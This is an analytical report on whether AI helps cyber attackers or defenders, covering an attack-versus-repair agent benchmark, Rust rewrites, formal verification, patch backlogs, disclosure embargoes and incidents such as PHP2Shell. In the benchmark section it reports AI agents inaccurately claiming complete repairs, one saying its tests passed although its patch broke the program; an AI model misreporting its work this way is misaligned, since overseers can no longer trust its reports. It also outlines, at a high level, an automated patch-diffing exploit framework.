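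Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger failures that automated tools detect. Someone who gets an odd result from a program may therefore not know whether it is a flaw. This is probably a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker who wants another customer's records will recognise them when they appear, but a defender looking for any flaw has to know what the designers intended.

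Defenders also have to keep the software working. Switching a program off is the surest way to stop an attack on it, but many less drastic repairs also block some legitimate use, because they reject unusual but legitimate requests along with malicious ones. Defenders therefore need to test that ordinary uses still work, and these are as impossible to test exhaustively as attacks. Attackers don't have to keep the software working, and an exploit that crashes the program afterwards, or works one time in ten, may be good enough for them.

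### The same flaws from both sides

In October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues compared attacking and defending directly in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They gave AI agents a flaw and asked for either an exploit or a repair. Their main tests use five private software environments. Four contain flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that still had no fix. The fifth is a protocol variant they constructed. No solutions to these flaws were public, so the agents could not look them up.

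Seven systems, each a model with its harness, had three hours per task. Sometimes they received only the instructions and sometimes also a hint about where in the code to look. Grading programs written by the researchers gave each exploit and each repair a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair earned credit only if the software still worked. The average scores by environment were:

| Environment | Attack | Repair | Repair minus attack |
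| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Attack scores were higher by 0.164 on average, but repair scores were higher in two of the five environments. In C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair, even with the hint. The results by system also went both ways:

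| Model | Harness | Attack | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| OpenAI model offered through Daybreak Blue | Codex | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenCode | 0.044 | 0.217 |

The three systems that scored higher at repair than at attack had repair scores between 0.200 and 0.233, about the same as Claude Opus 5's, but were much worse at attack. Refusals may have lowered the attack scores of OpenAI's models, though the model from Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for security work, scored no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence against this. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Opus 5 at attack and had the best repair score of all. Because it is an open-weight model,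 nobody can enforce its safeguards, and an attacker who used it instead of Claude Opus 5 would have lost very little capability on these tasks.

Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 memory flaws that were already public. Attackers and defenders received the same information about the crash each flaw causes. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in more repairs (175) than attacks (161), but the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no real difference. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. That is a worrying sign for defenders, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

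Repair scores were much higher here than in the private environments, no doubt partly because the test was more lenient. A repair passed if the patch applied, the program compiled and the exploit no longer had a visible effect.

### Why the advantage changes sides

Part of the variation comes from the kind of flaw. Twenty of the 209 flaws were use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already given back. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 and repaired 11. An attacker only has to trigger the mistake once, while a defender has to determine which part of the program is responsible for the memory, and the relevant code may be in several places. Writing outside a reserved block of memory is often easier to fix, since one added check may be enough. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 29 of 30 such flaws and exploited 23.

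Cryptography can favour the defender. In one environment, six systems averaged 0 at attack and 0.75 at repair on tasks involving broken or risky cryptographic algorithms. An attacker has to break the weak algorithm, but a defender can replace it with a standard one without knowing how to break it.

The agent's knowledge also matters, though less consistently. The hints about location raised average repair scores by 0.111 to 0.188 in three of the five private environments and made no difference in the other two. In one pair of runs in environment B, both agents stopped the original exploit. Only the agent with the hint also passed the additional security tests without breaking the program, so it scored 1 and the other scored 0.

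These results can't be combined into a single number for the balance between attack and defence. A repair score of 0.5 and an attack score of 0.333 don't mean that the defender is 50% better than the attacker, because the points reward different things. Stricter repair tests would have lowered the repair scores without any change in the agents. The researchers also didn't choose their five environments at random. In a further experiment with GPT-6 Sol, repair led by 0.067 over 15 matched pairs, but without environment A, attack led by 0.167. The researchers tested agents working alone, so their results can't show how well a maintainer would do with an agent's help.

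### When an attacker can answer the repair

The agents were poor judges of their own repairs. Of the 12 runs in the private environments where an agent reported a complete repair and the true score was known, 9 earned less than full credit. One agent reported that its tests had passed, although its patch had broken something the program was supposed to do. Asking for a more structured self-review changed the result in only one of nine pairs of runs.

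Stopping the known exploit did not always stop others. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals during the defenders' work in which the code stayed the same and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them, or 18 percent, at least one other exploit worked. Some of these intervals fell in the middle of a repair, so 18 percent is not the failure rate of finished patches. Many of the intervals also came from the same session. Still, a defender who stopped once the original exploit failed would often have left another way in.

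The researchers then let the two sides take turns. The defender changed the code, and an attacker who could read the patch, and sometimes the original exploit, tried to get in again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the source code. In one round that the researchers examined closely, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch, and a later attack succeeded.

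The attacker's 115 wins in 117 rounds are easy to overinterpret. The attacker also won a round if the defender's patch didn't compile or broke the program, so some wins required no new exploit. The researchers checked only five rounds in detail. The rounds were part of continuing sessions, so one bad repair early on could affect many later rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done badly at attack and somewhat better at repair when it worked on the tasks separately. Most likely, many of the wins came from bad repairs and fewer from clever ways around good ones, although the result for the software's owner is much the same in both cases.

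### Removing a whole class of flaws

A defender can also avoid much of this contest by making certain flaws impossible. DARPA's *TRACTOR*, a programme description from the American defence research agency, states that after more than twenty years of memory problems in C and C++, software engineers have come to agree that bug-finding tools are not enough and that it is better to use languages that reject unsafe programs before they run.

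Wallach (2026) gives an example in a conference talk on the programme. A C program reserves eight bytes for a password and keeps a separate value that records whether the login succeeded. It copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A long enough entry runs past the eight bytes and overwrites the recorded value, so the program lets the user in without the password. Google's Gemini model translated the program into Rust, a language that tracks the length of each piece of text, so a long entry could no longer overwrite the value.

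Rust prevents memory errors in two main ways. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler rejects any program that might use the memory after its owner has freed it. A running program also stops if it tries to write outside a list of values. In Rust, the FFmpeg flaw would have caused a crash instead of a write to the wrong memory. Programmers can still turn off some of the checks in sections marked unsafe, so defenders still need to search those sections for memory errors.

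Moving to a memory-safe language is attractive because it removes memory flaws without anyone having to find them, including flaws that no existing model can detect.

Rewriting code in Rust can prevent memory bugs, but other kinds of flaw remain. Rewriting WordPress in another programming language, for example, would not have removed the mismatch between its two lists. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced many of its basic commands with versions in Rust. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), these tools drew 44 security advisories, none of them for a memory bug. That supports the case for Rust, but a rewrite also replaces code that people have spent years searching for flaws with code that hardly anyone has searched.

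Until recently, the main objection was the cost of rewriting so much old code, but AI has lowered that cost considerably. According to Botmonster Tech, AI agents moved the 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes a port that produced 800,000 lines of Rust, which Botmonster Tech says took three months. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

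Translating a program into another language poses the same problem as repairing it, because the new version has to preserve everything the old one did. When Google's security team moved giflib, a C library for reading images, to Rust, it used differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and looks for differences. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one, but that the AI's translations still needed human oversight. An ordinary security repair has no such reference for correct behavior. Even in a translation, the reference is imperfect, because a faithful translation copies the old program's logic bugs too.

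Making the attack surface smaller is less glamorous than searching for flaws, but it often takes less work. An owner can remove features nobody uses, close network connections and require a login before the program accepts complicated requests. If WordPress had accepted bundles of requests only from logged-in users, an anonymous visitor could not have exploited the mismatch, even with the faulty code still in place. In the chain calculation, one such change can close a step that hundreds of paths share.

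### A proof that covers every input

The strongest form of protection combines a small program with a mathematical proof about it. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. A microkernel keeps only the essential functions and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verified kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, the low-level language closest to machine instructions. Linux, by comparison, has tens of millions of lines.

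The proof works by refinement, in three stages:

1. The engineers write an abstract specification, which defines what every operation of the kernel should do.
2. They prove that everything the C code can do is something the specification allows. If B(C) is the set of possible behaviours of the code and B(S) the set that the specification allows, they prove that B(C) ⊆ B(S).
3. They prove that every behaviour in B(S) has some desirable property, for example that no program can change memory without permission. Every behaviour of the code must then have it too.

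Proving confidentiality takes more work because the proof must compare pairs of runs and show that an observer sees the same thing in both, whatever secret another program holds. A program called Isabelle checks each step of the proofs.

Once engineers have proved a property of their C code, no attacker can find an input that violates it, however good the attacker's model is, as long as the engineers' assumptions hold. Unlike testing, a proof therefore gives the defender evidence about all inputs, and a machine can check that evidence as reliably as it can check an exploit.

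This used to take an enormous amount of work. Zhang and colleagues report that the original project took about 20 person-years, which comes to roughly two lines of C verified per working day. The proofs have since grown to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and engineers have to update them whenever the kernel changes.

A proof also applies only to a particular version on a particular kind of processor. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of this work, finished the first correctness proof for a version that supports programs with different levels of importance on one machine, such as those in a car, but only for RISC-V processors. In August, it completed the confidentiality proof for the 64-bit Arm architecture. Security proofs can restrict what software does, too. Until 2026, the confidentiality proof required developers to set in advance how much time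 each group of programs would get, with no changes while the system ran. Proofcraft had to design and verify a more flexible scheduler to remove that restriction.

### What a proof leaves out

Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, calls the kernel bug-free in a strong sense, "subject to assumptions". The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor behaves as documented and that the short sections of assembly and the code that starts the kernel are correct. It doesn't cover the programs that run on top. A payroll application on seL4 can still show one employee another's salary, although seL4 can prevent a break-in there from spreading to the rest of the machine.

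Timing is another gap. Processors keep recently used data in a fast memory called a cache. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that one program can measure how long its own memory accesses take and work out which memory another program has used. Ordinary memory protection doesn't prevent this. seL4's existing proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing leaks, so an attacker could exploit one without contradicting the proof. Researchers are working on protection against these leaks.

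The specification may also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checker can't verify that the mathematical model matches the real program, or that the specification matches what its owners want. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are good. Researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, and it produced something close to the version in a well-known research paper. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd. Specifications written by leading AI models scored close to 100 percent on syntax and about 46 percent on agreement with the real code.

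In another of their examples, someone asked an AI tool to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool added the condition that x must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement never applies and can be formally proved. A security proof with an impossible condition would also be valid but useless.

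The checker can also be at fault, though this is much rarer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean that affected its ability to reject false proofs, and recommends extra tests for proofs written by AI. But a checker is a small program that many people rely on, so a reviewer's time is probably better spent on the specification.

### How far AI has cut the cost of proofs

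In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification much cheaper. He thought language models were well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again, so their tendency to make things up does little harm. His argument largely held up over the next twelve months.

Progress on seL4 itself was modest at first. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that could run on a company's own computers, and in early 2026 it proved 51.67 percent of 660 important seL4 theorems. The best previous result was 27.06 percent, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. The task was much easier than verifying a new kernel, because people had already stated and proved all of these theorems, and the model received the relevant definitions and supporting results.

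By June, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, had reported a completed project in which verifying part of the Move programming language took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI saved about four-fifths of the time.

The largest change came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a few weeks of work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into statements about every possible input and then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

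The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Finding bugs is a useful side effect of attempting a proof, because the proof can't be completed where the code is wrong. A fuzzer can miss a flaw like the one in FFmpeg for years because so few inputs trigger it, but a proof about all inputs has to cover them.

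These proofs establish much less than seL4's. A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer or show private data to the wrong person. The proofs cover 239 entry points, but not every way of using the libraries, and they assume a simplified computer that runs one thread of work at a time. OpenNET reports that they don't cover problems with multithreading, the way programs load shared code, or faulty hardware. Anthropic also failed to prove some of its targets and has published the specifications for others to try.

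AI can now prove more where a precise standard exists. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs verify its core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. Cryptographic protocols suit this kind of proof because their designers have usually stated exactly what an eavesdropper must not be able to do.

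Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if proofs become easy enough to produce, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois specialises in formal methods, so its optimism isn't surprising, but the idea no longer looks far-fetched for memory errors in widely used libraries. Most business software is harder because nobody has written down precisely who may see which record under which circumstances. Someone who understands the business has to do that before an AI system can prove anything useful about the software.

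Defenders also have to adopt the safer code that AI helps produce. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor expects AI to reduce the cost of specifications and proofs, but notes that organisations may not use verified code even when it exists. A company that takes months to install an ordinary security fix will probably take at least as long to replace a working library with a verified one.

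## From a found flaw to a closed one

An outside audit found a flaw in PHP in 2024, but the flaw stayed open for about two years, until the developers released an emergency fix in October 2026. Premise 4 of the argument from equal access is that defenders close the flaws they find before anyone uses them. Whether they do depends on the work that follows a successful search, and better search tools speed up only part of that work.

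### What happens to a finding

Someone first has to check whether the reported flaw is real. This can take minutes if the report includes a working exploit, and much longer if it describes only a suspicion. False reports take up the same people's time. If half of all reports are false, and each takes as long to dismiss as a true one takes to confirm, a team can confirm only half as many real flaws as it could with no false reports.

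A finder who doesn't own the code then reports the flaw privately to whoever does. Both sides usually agree to an embargo, a period in which they say nothing publicly about the flaw while the maker prepares a fix. Finders set deadlines because some makers would otherwise never act. In 2021 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, settled on giving makers 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it before the team publishes details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days. The private mailing list on which Linux distributors share news of flaws has allowed at most 14 days.

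Writing the fix may take an hour or a year, depending on how much other software relies on the faulty behaviour. If testing shows that the fix stops only the original exploit, the work starts again.

The time it takes to release and install a fix depends mostly on the kind of system. Browsers are the quickest to be fixed. Google has released security fixes for Chrome every week since 2023, and the browser downloads them automatically, so most users only have to restart it.

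An administrator usually has to install fixes on servers. Microsoft has long released most of its fixes once a month, and many companies test them on a few machines before installing them everywhere. Even WordPress's forced update in July had not reached every site a month later.

A hospital generally can't change the software in an infusion pump or a scanner. The maker has to do that and show that the device still treats patients safely. In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers to warn customers within 30 days of learning of a flaw that puts patients at unacceptable risk, and to distribute a fix within 60 days. The hospital then has to take each device out of use to install the fix.

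Industrial controllers are often the slowest systems to get fixed. A chemical process controller may run for a year or more between planned shutdowns, and restarting it early could cost more than the operator expects to lose from an attack. A fix that arrives a week after a shutdown may wait until the next one, even if everyone does their job well.

Because these times add up, speeding up one stage may shorten the total only a little. Suppose that finding a flaw takes one day, checking it takes two, fixing it, testing the fix and releasing it take seven each, and installing it takes 30, for a total of 54 days. An AI system that found and fixed the flaw instantly would still leave 46 days.

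### When findings arrive faster than fixes

That calculation assumes that someone starts work on each flaw immediately. If 100 valid findings arrive every week and a team fixes 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and 520 flaws are waiting after half a year. A new finding at the back of the line waits six and a half weeks before anyone looks at it. If a search tool found twice as many flaws, the backlog would reach 3,120 in the same half year.

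A team that keeps up on average can still have a long queue, because findings arrive unevenly and some fixes take much longer than others. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and random repair times, a team that can fix μ flaws a week and receives γ has an average of γ/(μ − γ) open. A team that can fix 100 a week therefore has an average of four open flaws when 80 arrive each week, 19 when 95 arrive and 99 when 99 arrive. Most of the benefit of extra staff comes from having some spare capacity.

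Real repair times vary more than this model assumes. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, studied more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects, which Google's fuzzing service had found between 2016 and 2024. The repair times had a heavy tail, meaning that very long delays were much more common than in the standard model. Their estimates suggest that, for long delays, the density of repair times falls roughly as t^(−u), with u between 2 and 3. The expected further wait for a flaw that has already been open for time t is then

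t / (u − 2)

With u = 2.5, a flaw that has been open for 30 days will stay open for another 60 on average, and one that has been open for 300 days will stay open for another 600. The longer a project has neglected a flaw, the longer it will probably continue to neglect it. An average repair time doesn't show these neglected flaws, which attackers have years to find.

The 520 waiting flaws existed before anyone found them, and fixing 80 a week is better than never searching and fixing none. But Faghani (2026) argues in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* that finding too many flaws can do harm. He simulated a company of 260 connected systems and increased the speed of discovery up to tenfold. Once valid findings exceeded the capacity to fix them, the backlog grew, and intruders took over more of the company's important systems.

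One reason is that overloaded staff sort reports badly, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Faghani models the quality of sorting as

Q = 1 / (1 + g(L − 1))

where L is the number of valid findings divided by the number staff can handle, and g measures how badly overload affects them. The formula applies when L is above 1. With g = 1 and three times as many findings as staff can handle, quality drops to a third. This seems realistic to anyone who has seen a shared inbox fill up.

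His larger result depends on a more doubtful assumption, that a flaw adds to the danger only after someone has found it. In the simulation, every discovery therefore makes the company less safe until it repairs the flaw. The assumption is reasonable if news of the finding leaks, or if attackers use the same tools and find the same flaws at about the same time. It is wrong for flaws that attackers already know, such as the one in cPanel, because every week without a search helps the attackers. A defender with a full queue should probably keep searching the most exposed systems and spend less on the rest.

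### Speeding up both sides

Yun and colleagues also model what happens when AI makes everything faster. New flaws arrive at a steady rate, the defender can patch a fixed number per unit of time, and attackers exploit flaws in proportion to how many are open. A flaw no longer counts as open once someone patches or exploits it. In their example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender can patch 2.5.

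The researchers then multiply the rates of arrival, patching and exploitation by four. The distribution of the number of open flaws stays the same, because the same process just runs faster. But successful exploits come four times as often, rising from 2.06 per unit of time to 8.24. If patching stays at its old speed while the other two rates quadruple, exploits rise to 13.23.

These figures look too low. In a steady state, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive. If five arrive and the defender patches at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must end in exploits, and the last case should have at least 17.5 exploits. But the fourfold increase doesn't depend on the exact figures, because it follows from the faster clock.

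This result depends on flaws arriving four times as fast. If only patching and exploitation sped up, the defender could patch ten flaws per unit of time while five still arrived. The backlog would almost disappear, and exploits would fall to about 0.1. Equal acceleration therefore helps a defender whose supply of new flaws stays the same, but hurts one whose new code and incoming reports grow as fast as its tools improve. Public vulnerability records more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, so the supply of known flaws, at least, has been growing quickly.

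In that model a flaw drops out after its first exploit, but in practice a known way in attracts more attackers. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, let the number of attackers working on each flaw grow while it stays open. Three rates matter:

- κ is the net growth rate of the group of attackers: the rate at which each attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers carry out their exploit and leave.
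- δ is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws.
- μ − γ is the repair capacity left after keeping up with new flaws.

The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if κ is smaller than both δ and μ − γ. The first condition comes from discovery. The number of attackers grows as e^(κt), while the chance that the defender still hasn't found the flaw falls as e^(−δt). If κ is larger than δ, their product, e^((κ−δ)t), grows without limit, and the few flaws that stay open for a very long time are open to so many attackers that the average becomes infinite.

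No real flaw is attacked infinitely many times, because attackers eventually run out of targets or lose interest. In a second version of the model, where attackers' interest fades, the average number of attacks stays finite. The condition is more useful as a warning that, beyond a certain point, a few neglected flaws will cause most of the damage.

Speeding up both sides equally can push a defender past that point. In the example, κ is 0.15, δ is 0.25 and μ − γ is 0.20, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. Doubling the defender's discovery and patching rates raises δ to 0.50 and μ − γ to 1.20. Doubling the rate at which attackers attract others raises κ to 0.55, because attackers leave no faster than before. The attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of exploits is infinite. If every rate doubled, including the arrival of new flaws and the departure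 of attackers, the average would stay at 34 and everything would happen twice as fast, as in the model by Yun and colleagues.

Cosandal and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed budget if a unit of discovery costs as much as a unit of patching. The defender should first fund enough patching to match the arrival of new flaws, then split the rest equally between patching and discovery. With a budget of 0.7 and new flaws arriving at a rate of 0.3, 0.5 goes to patching and 0.2 to discovery. A company that spends its whole AI budget on finding flaws is probably far from this split.

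### Making an attack not worth the effort

Defenders don't have to win every race if attackers decide not to enter. Majumdar and Chavan use their Stackelberg game to work out when that happens. Once the defences are in place, the attacker chooses an amount of search effort, a. The expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Here v is the attacker's gain per unit of time while an exploit works, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. The defender discovers flaws at rate m and ends a successful break-in at rate μ. The fraction ra/(ra + m) is the attacker's chance of finding the flaw first, and v/μ is the average gain from doing so.

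The first small amount of effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c. Since further effort earns less and less, the attacker won't search at all if

mμ ≥ vr/c

The product of the discovery and repair rates has to reach a threshold to stop the attacks, so speed at one can make up for slowness at the other. In the paper's illustration, v is 4 and r and c are both 1, so the threshold is 4. A defender with m = μ = 1 has a 50 percent chance of a break-in. Doubling either rate lowers that chance to about 29 percent, and doubling both stops the attacks. Faster repair also shortens the break-ins that still happen.

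If AI makes attackers' searches ten times as productive, the threshold rises tenfold, but because a defender's discovery and repair rates multiply, a defender who improves both needs to make each only about 3.2 times as fast. When Majumdar and Chavan modelled very cheap attacks, the best plan put all the extra money into repair. Including expected losses, it cost the defender 4.10 units, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could only buy more discovery. Their numbers are illustrative, so they show how the trade-off works, not how much a real company should spend.

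The condition fits a spy who wants to stay inside a network for months. It fits a thief much less well, because someone who copies a customer database in the first hour loses little if the company ends the break-in on the second day. The condition is also harder to meet for shared software. An attacker can profit from a WordPress exploit on every site that lacks the fix, so v may be far too large for any realistic m and μ.

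### What a fix tells attackers

For people who haven't installed a patch, the danger is often greater the day after its release than the day before, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. If the new version checks the length of a name, the old one presumably accepted names that were too long. An attacker who compares the two versions may have a few dozen lines to study instead of a million. The models don't account for this danger. In the models, a fix ends the flaw.

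Attackers have developed exploits for newly disclosed flaws for decades, but it took skill and time. In a 2026 case cited by Cosandal and colleagues, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits for newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printing. The first break-in came in under four hours, and the attacker went on to compromise at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Few organisations can install a fix in four hours, even if they see the announcement immediately.

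In November Google reported a system that removes the human attacker from the process. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the framework, which Google calls exploit_agent, continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch. When a fix appears, it infers what the flaw was, writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents this as a threshold in attackers' use of AI agents. The tools left plenty of traces, which gives defenders who watch their systems some chance of catching them.

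Faster fixes wouldn't stop every attack. Of the 884 flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, attackers used nearly a third on or before the day the flaws became public, according to the security firm VulnCheck. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Better detection could explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

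Attackers may not need the patch to find an exploit. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, discovered that his AI agents could find one before the public fix was available when he told them roughly what the flaw was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" seems to be enough.

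A rumour of a flaw helps an attacker's search in two ways. The attacker learns where to look, and if that narrows the search from 1,000 files to ten, each run is about 100 times as likely to examine the right one. The attacker also learns that there is something to find, so it's worth continuing after a hundred failures. Kues had given his model the same encouragement in the WordPress search.

This is a serious problem for embargoes, which were designed for a time when a vague hint was nearly useless. Open-source developers have to discuss a fix somewhere, and readers of Schneier's blog point out that chat channels leak and attackers run programs that watch public code for changes. Even an unusual request for everyone to be available on Wednesday evening could be a clue.

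### PHP2Shell

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, known as PHP2Shell, involved most of these difficulties. PHP runs on roughly 70 percent of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had come up in the external audit of 2024. The developers had several ways to fix it and disliked all of them. One would have broken existing programs, another could have let attackers overload servers, and another would have required changes to many extensions that other people maintained.

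Work on the fix stopped and restarted for months. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run commands on a server, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had plenty of other work. The case is worrying because these reasons to hesitate were sensible at the time. The team could not know that stronger AI models would soon change how dangerous the flaw was.

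In August 2026 an outside review involving AI companies drew serious attention to both flaws. The fixes came out on October 21, between seven and twelve weeks later. News of the flaws got out before the developers were ready, so they published information earlier than planned. In the headline of *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) describes the disclosure as a stumble "across the finish line".

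The US National Security Agency (NSA) responded with an urgent warning (Jacobson, 2026, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*). Greig writes that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

The attacks were smaller than many people had feared. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. By contrast, mass attacks began within two days of the WordPress fix in July.

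Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. The low number of attacks doesn't settle this, because the flaws may have been hard to exploit or owners may have closed their sites in time. Comparing sites that stayed online without the fix would help separate the two explanations. Taking a site down for a day was probably still reasonable for an owner who had a few hours to decide and couldn't tell a fake exploit from a real one, but doing so every week would be too expensive.

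### The cost of hurrying

Installing fixes quickly can also cause failures. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes…*, 2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

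So only one of the five outages is direct evidence that hurried patching does harm. In a better-known case of a bad update, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file in July 2024 that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The file updated a security product and didn't fix a flaw in Windows, but the crashes show how much damage one untested change can do when it reaches every machine at once.

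A company can estimate whether to test a fix before installing it. Suppose one fix in 200 would cause an outage costing $100,000, a week of testing would catch the problem, and a break-in would cost $1 million. Testing saves $500 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below $500/$1,000,000, or 0.05 percent. For a public website with a flaw that attackers are already using, the chance is surely higher, so the company should install the fix at once. For a machine that outsiders can't reach, the chance may well be lower. A hospital would also have to include the harm to patients if a pump stopped working, which could make a week of testing the better choice even for a dangerous flaw.

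### Ways to close the gap

Automatic repair is the most direct way to shorten the queue of unfixed flaws. In Faghani's simulation, with discovery at eight times its normal speed and a network centered on a few heavily connected systems, doubling the capacity to fix flaws lowered the risk score to 0.657. Segmentation, which adds barriers that make it harder for an intruder to spread between systems, lowered it only to 0.828. Using both lowered it to 0.623. Faghani's abstract says that segmentation can help more than faster repair in such networks, but faster repair helped more in these results. The data are invented, and a different barrier strength could easily change the order.

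AI repair agents would help only if their repairs were good, and many repairs that stopped the original exploit left another one working. The agents also can't settle every dispute. An AI system could have written all of the PHP team's possible fixes in an afternoon, but the team would still have had to decide whose programs to break. The system might have helped more by testing each fix on thousands of extensions and reporting which extensions failed.

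Forced updates shorten the last stage, which is often the longest. They work well for browsers and fairly well for WordPress. Makers can reduce the risk of another failure like CrowdStrike's by sending an update to 1 percent of machines first and waiting a day. But attackers can study the update during that day, while the other 99 percent remain vulnerable. A maker facing something like exploit_agent may have only hours for this trial. Forced updates are also a bad idea for devices that must not restart without warning, including most hospital equipment and industrial controllers.

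Shorter embargoes make sense if flaws no longer stay secret for long. If the chance that someone leaks or rediscovers a flaw is the same each day, then at the older rediscovery rate of about 13 percent a year, a 90-day embargo fails roughly 3 percent of the time. At 1 percent a day, a 90-day embargo would fail 60 percent of the time, and a 14-day embargo 13 percent of the time. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier quotes, thinks the new speed of discovery is incompatible with existing embargo practices in open source. However, a shorter deadline is useful only if the fix is ready by then. With a 14-day limit in August, the PHP flaws would have become public about two months before the fixes were ready, unless the deadline had forced the team to decide faster.

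Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously and virtual patching, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post. A virtual patch is a filter in front of a website that blocks requests resembling the attack. Companies that deliver web traffic for millions of sites can install one for all of them within minutes, while the owners prepare the real update. A filter may miss some versions of the attack, and its rules can reveal the flaw much as a patch does, but it gives time to owners who would otherwise have to shut down.

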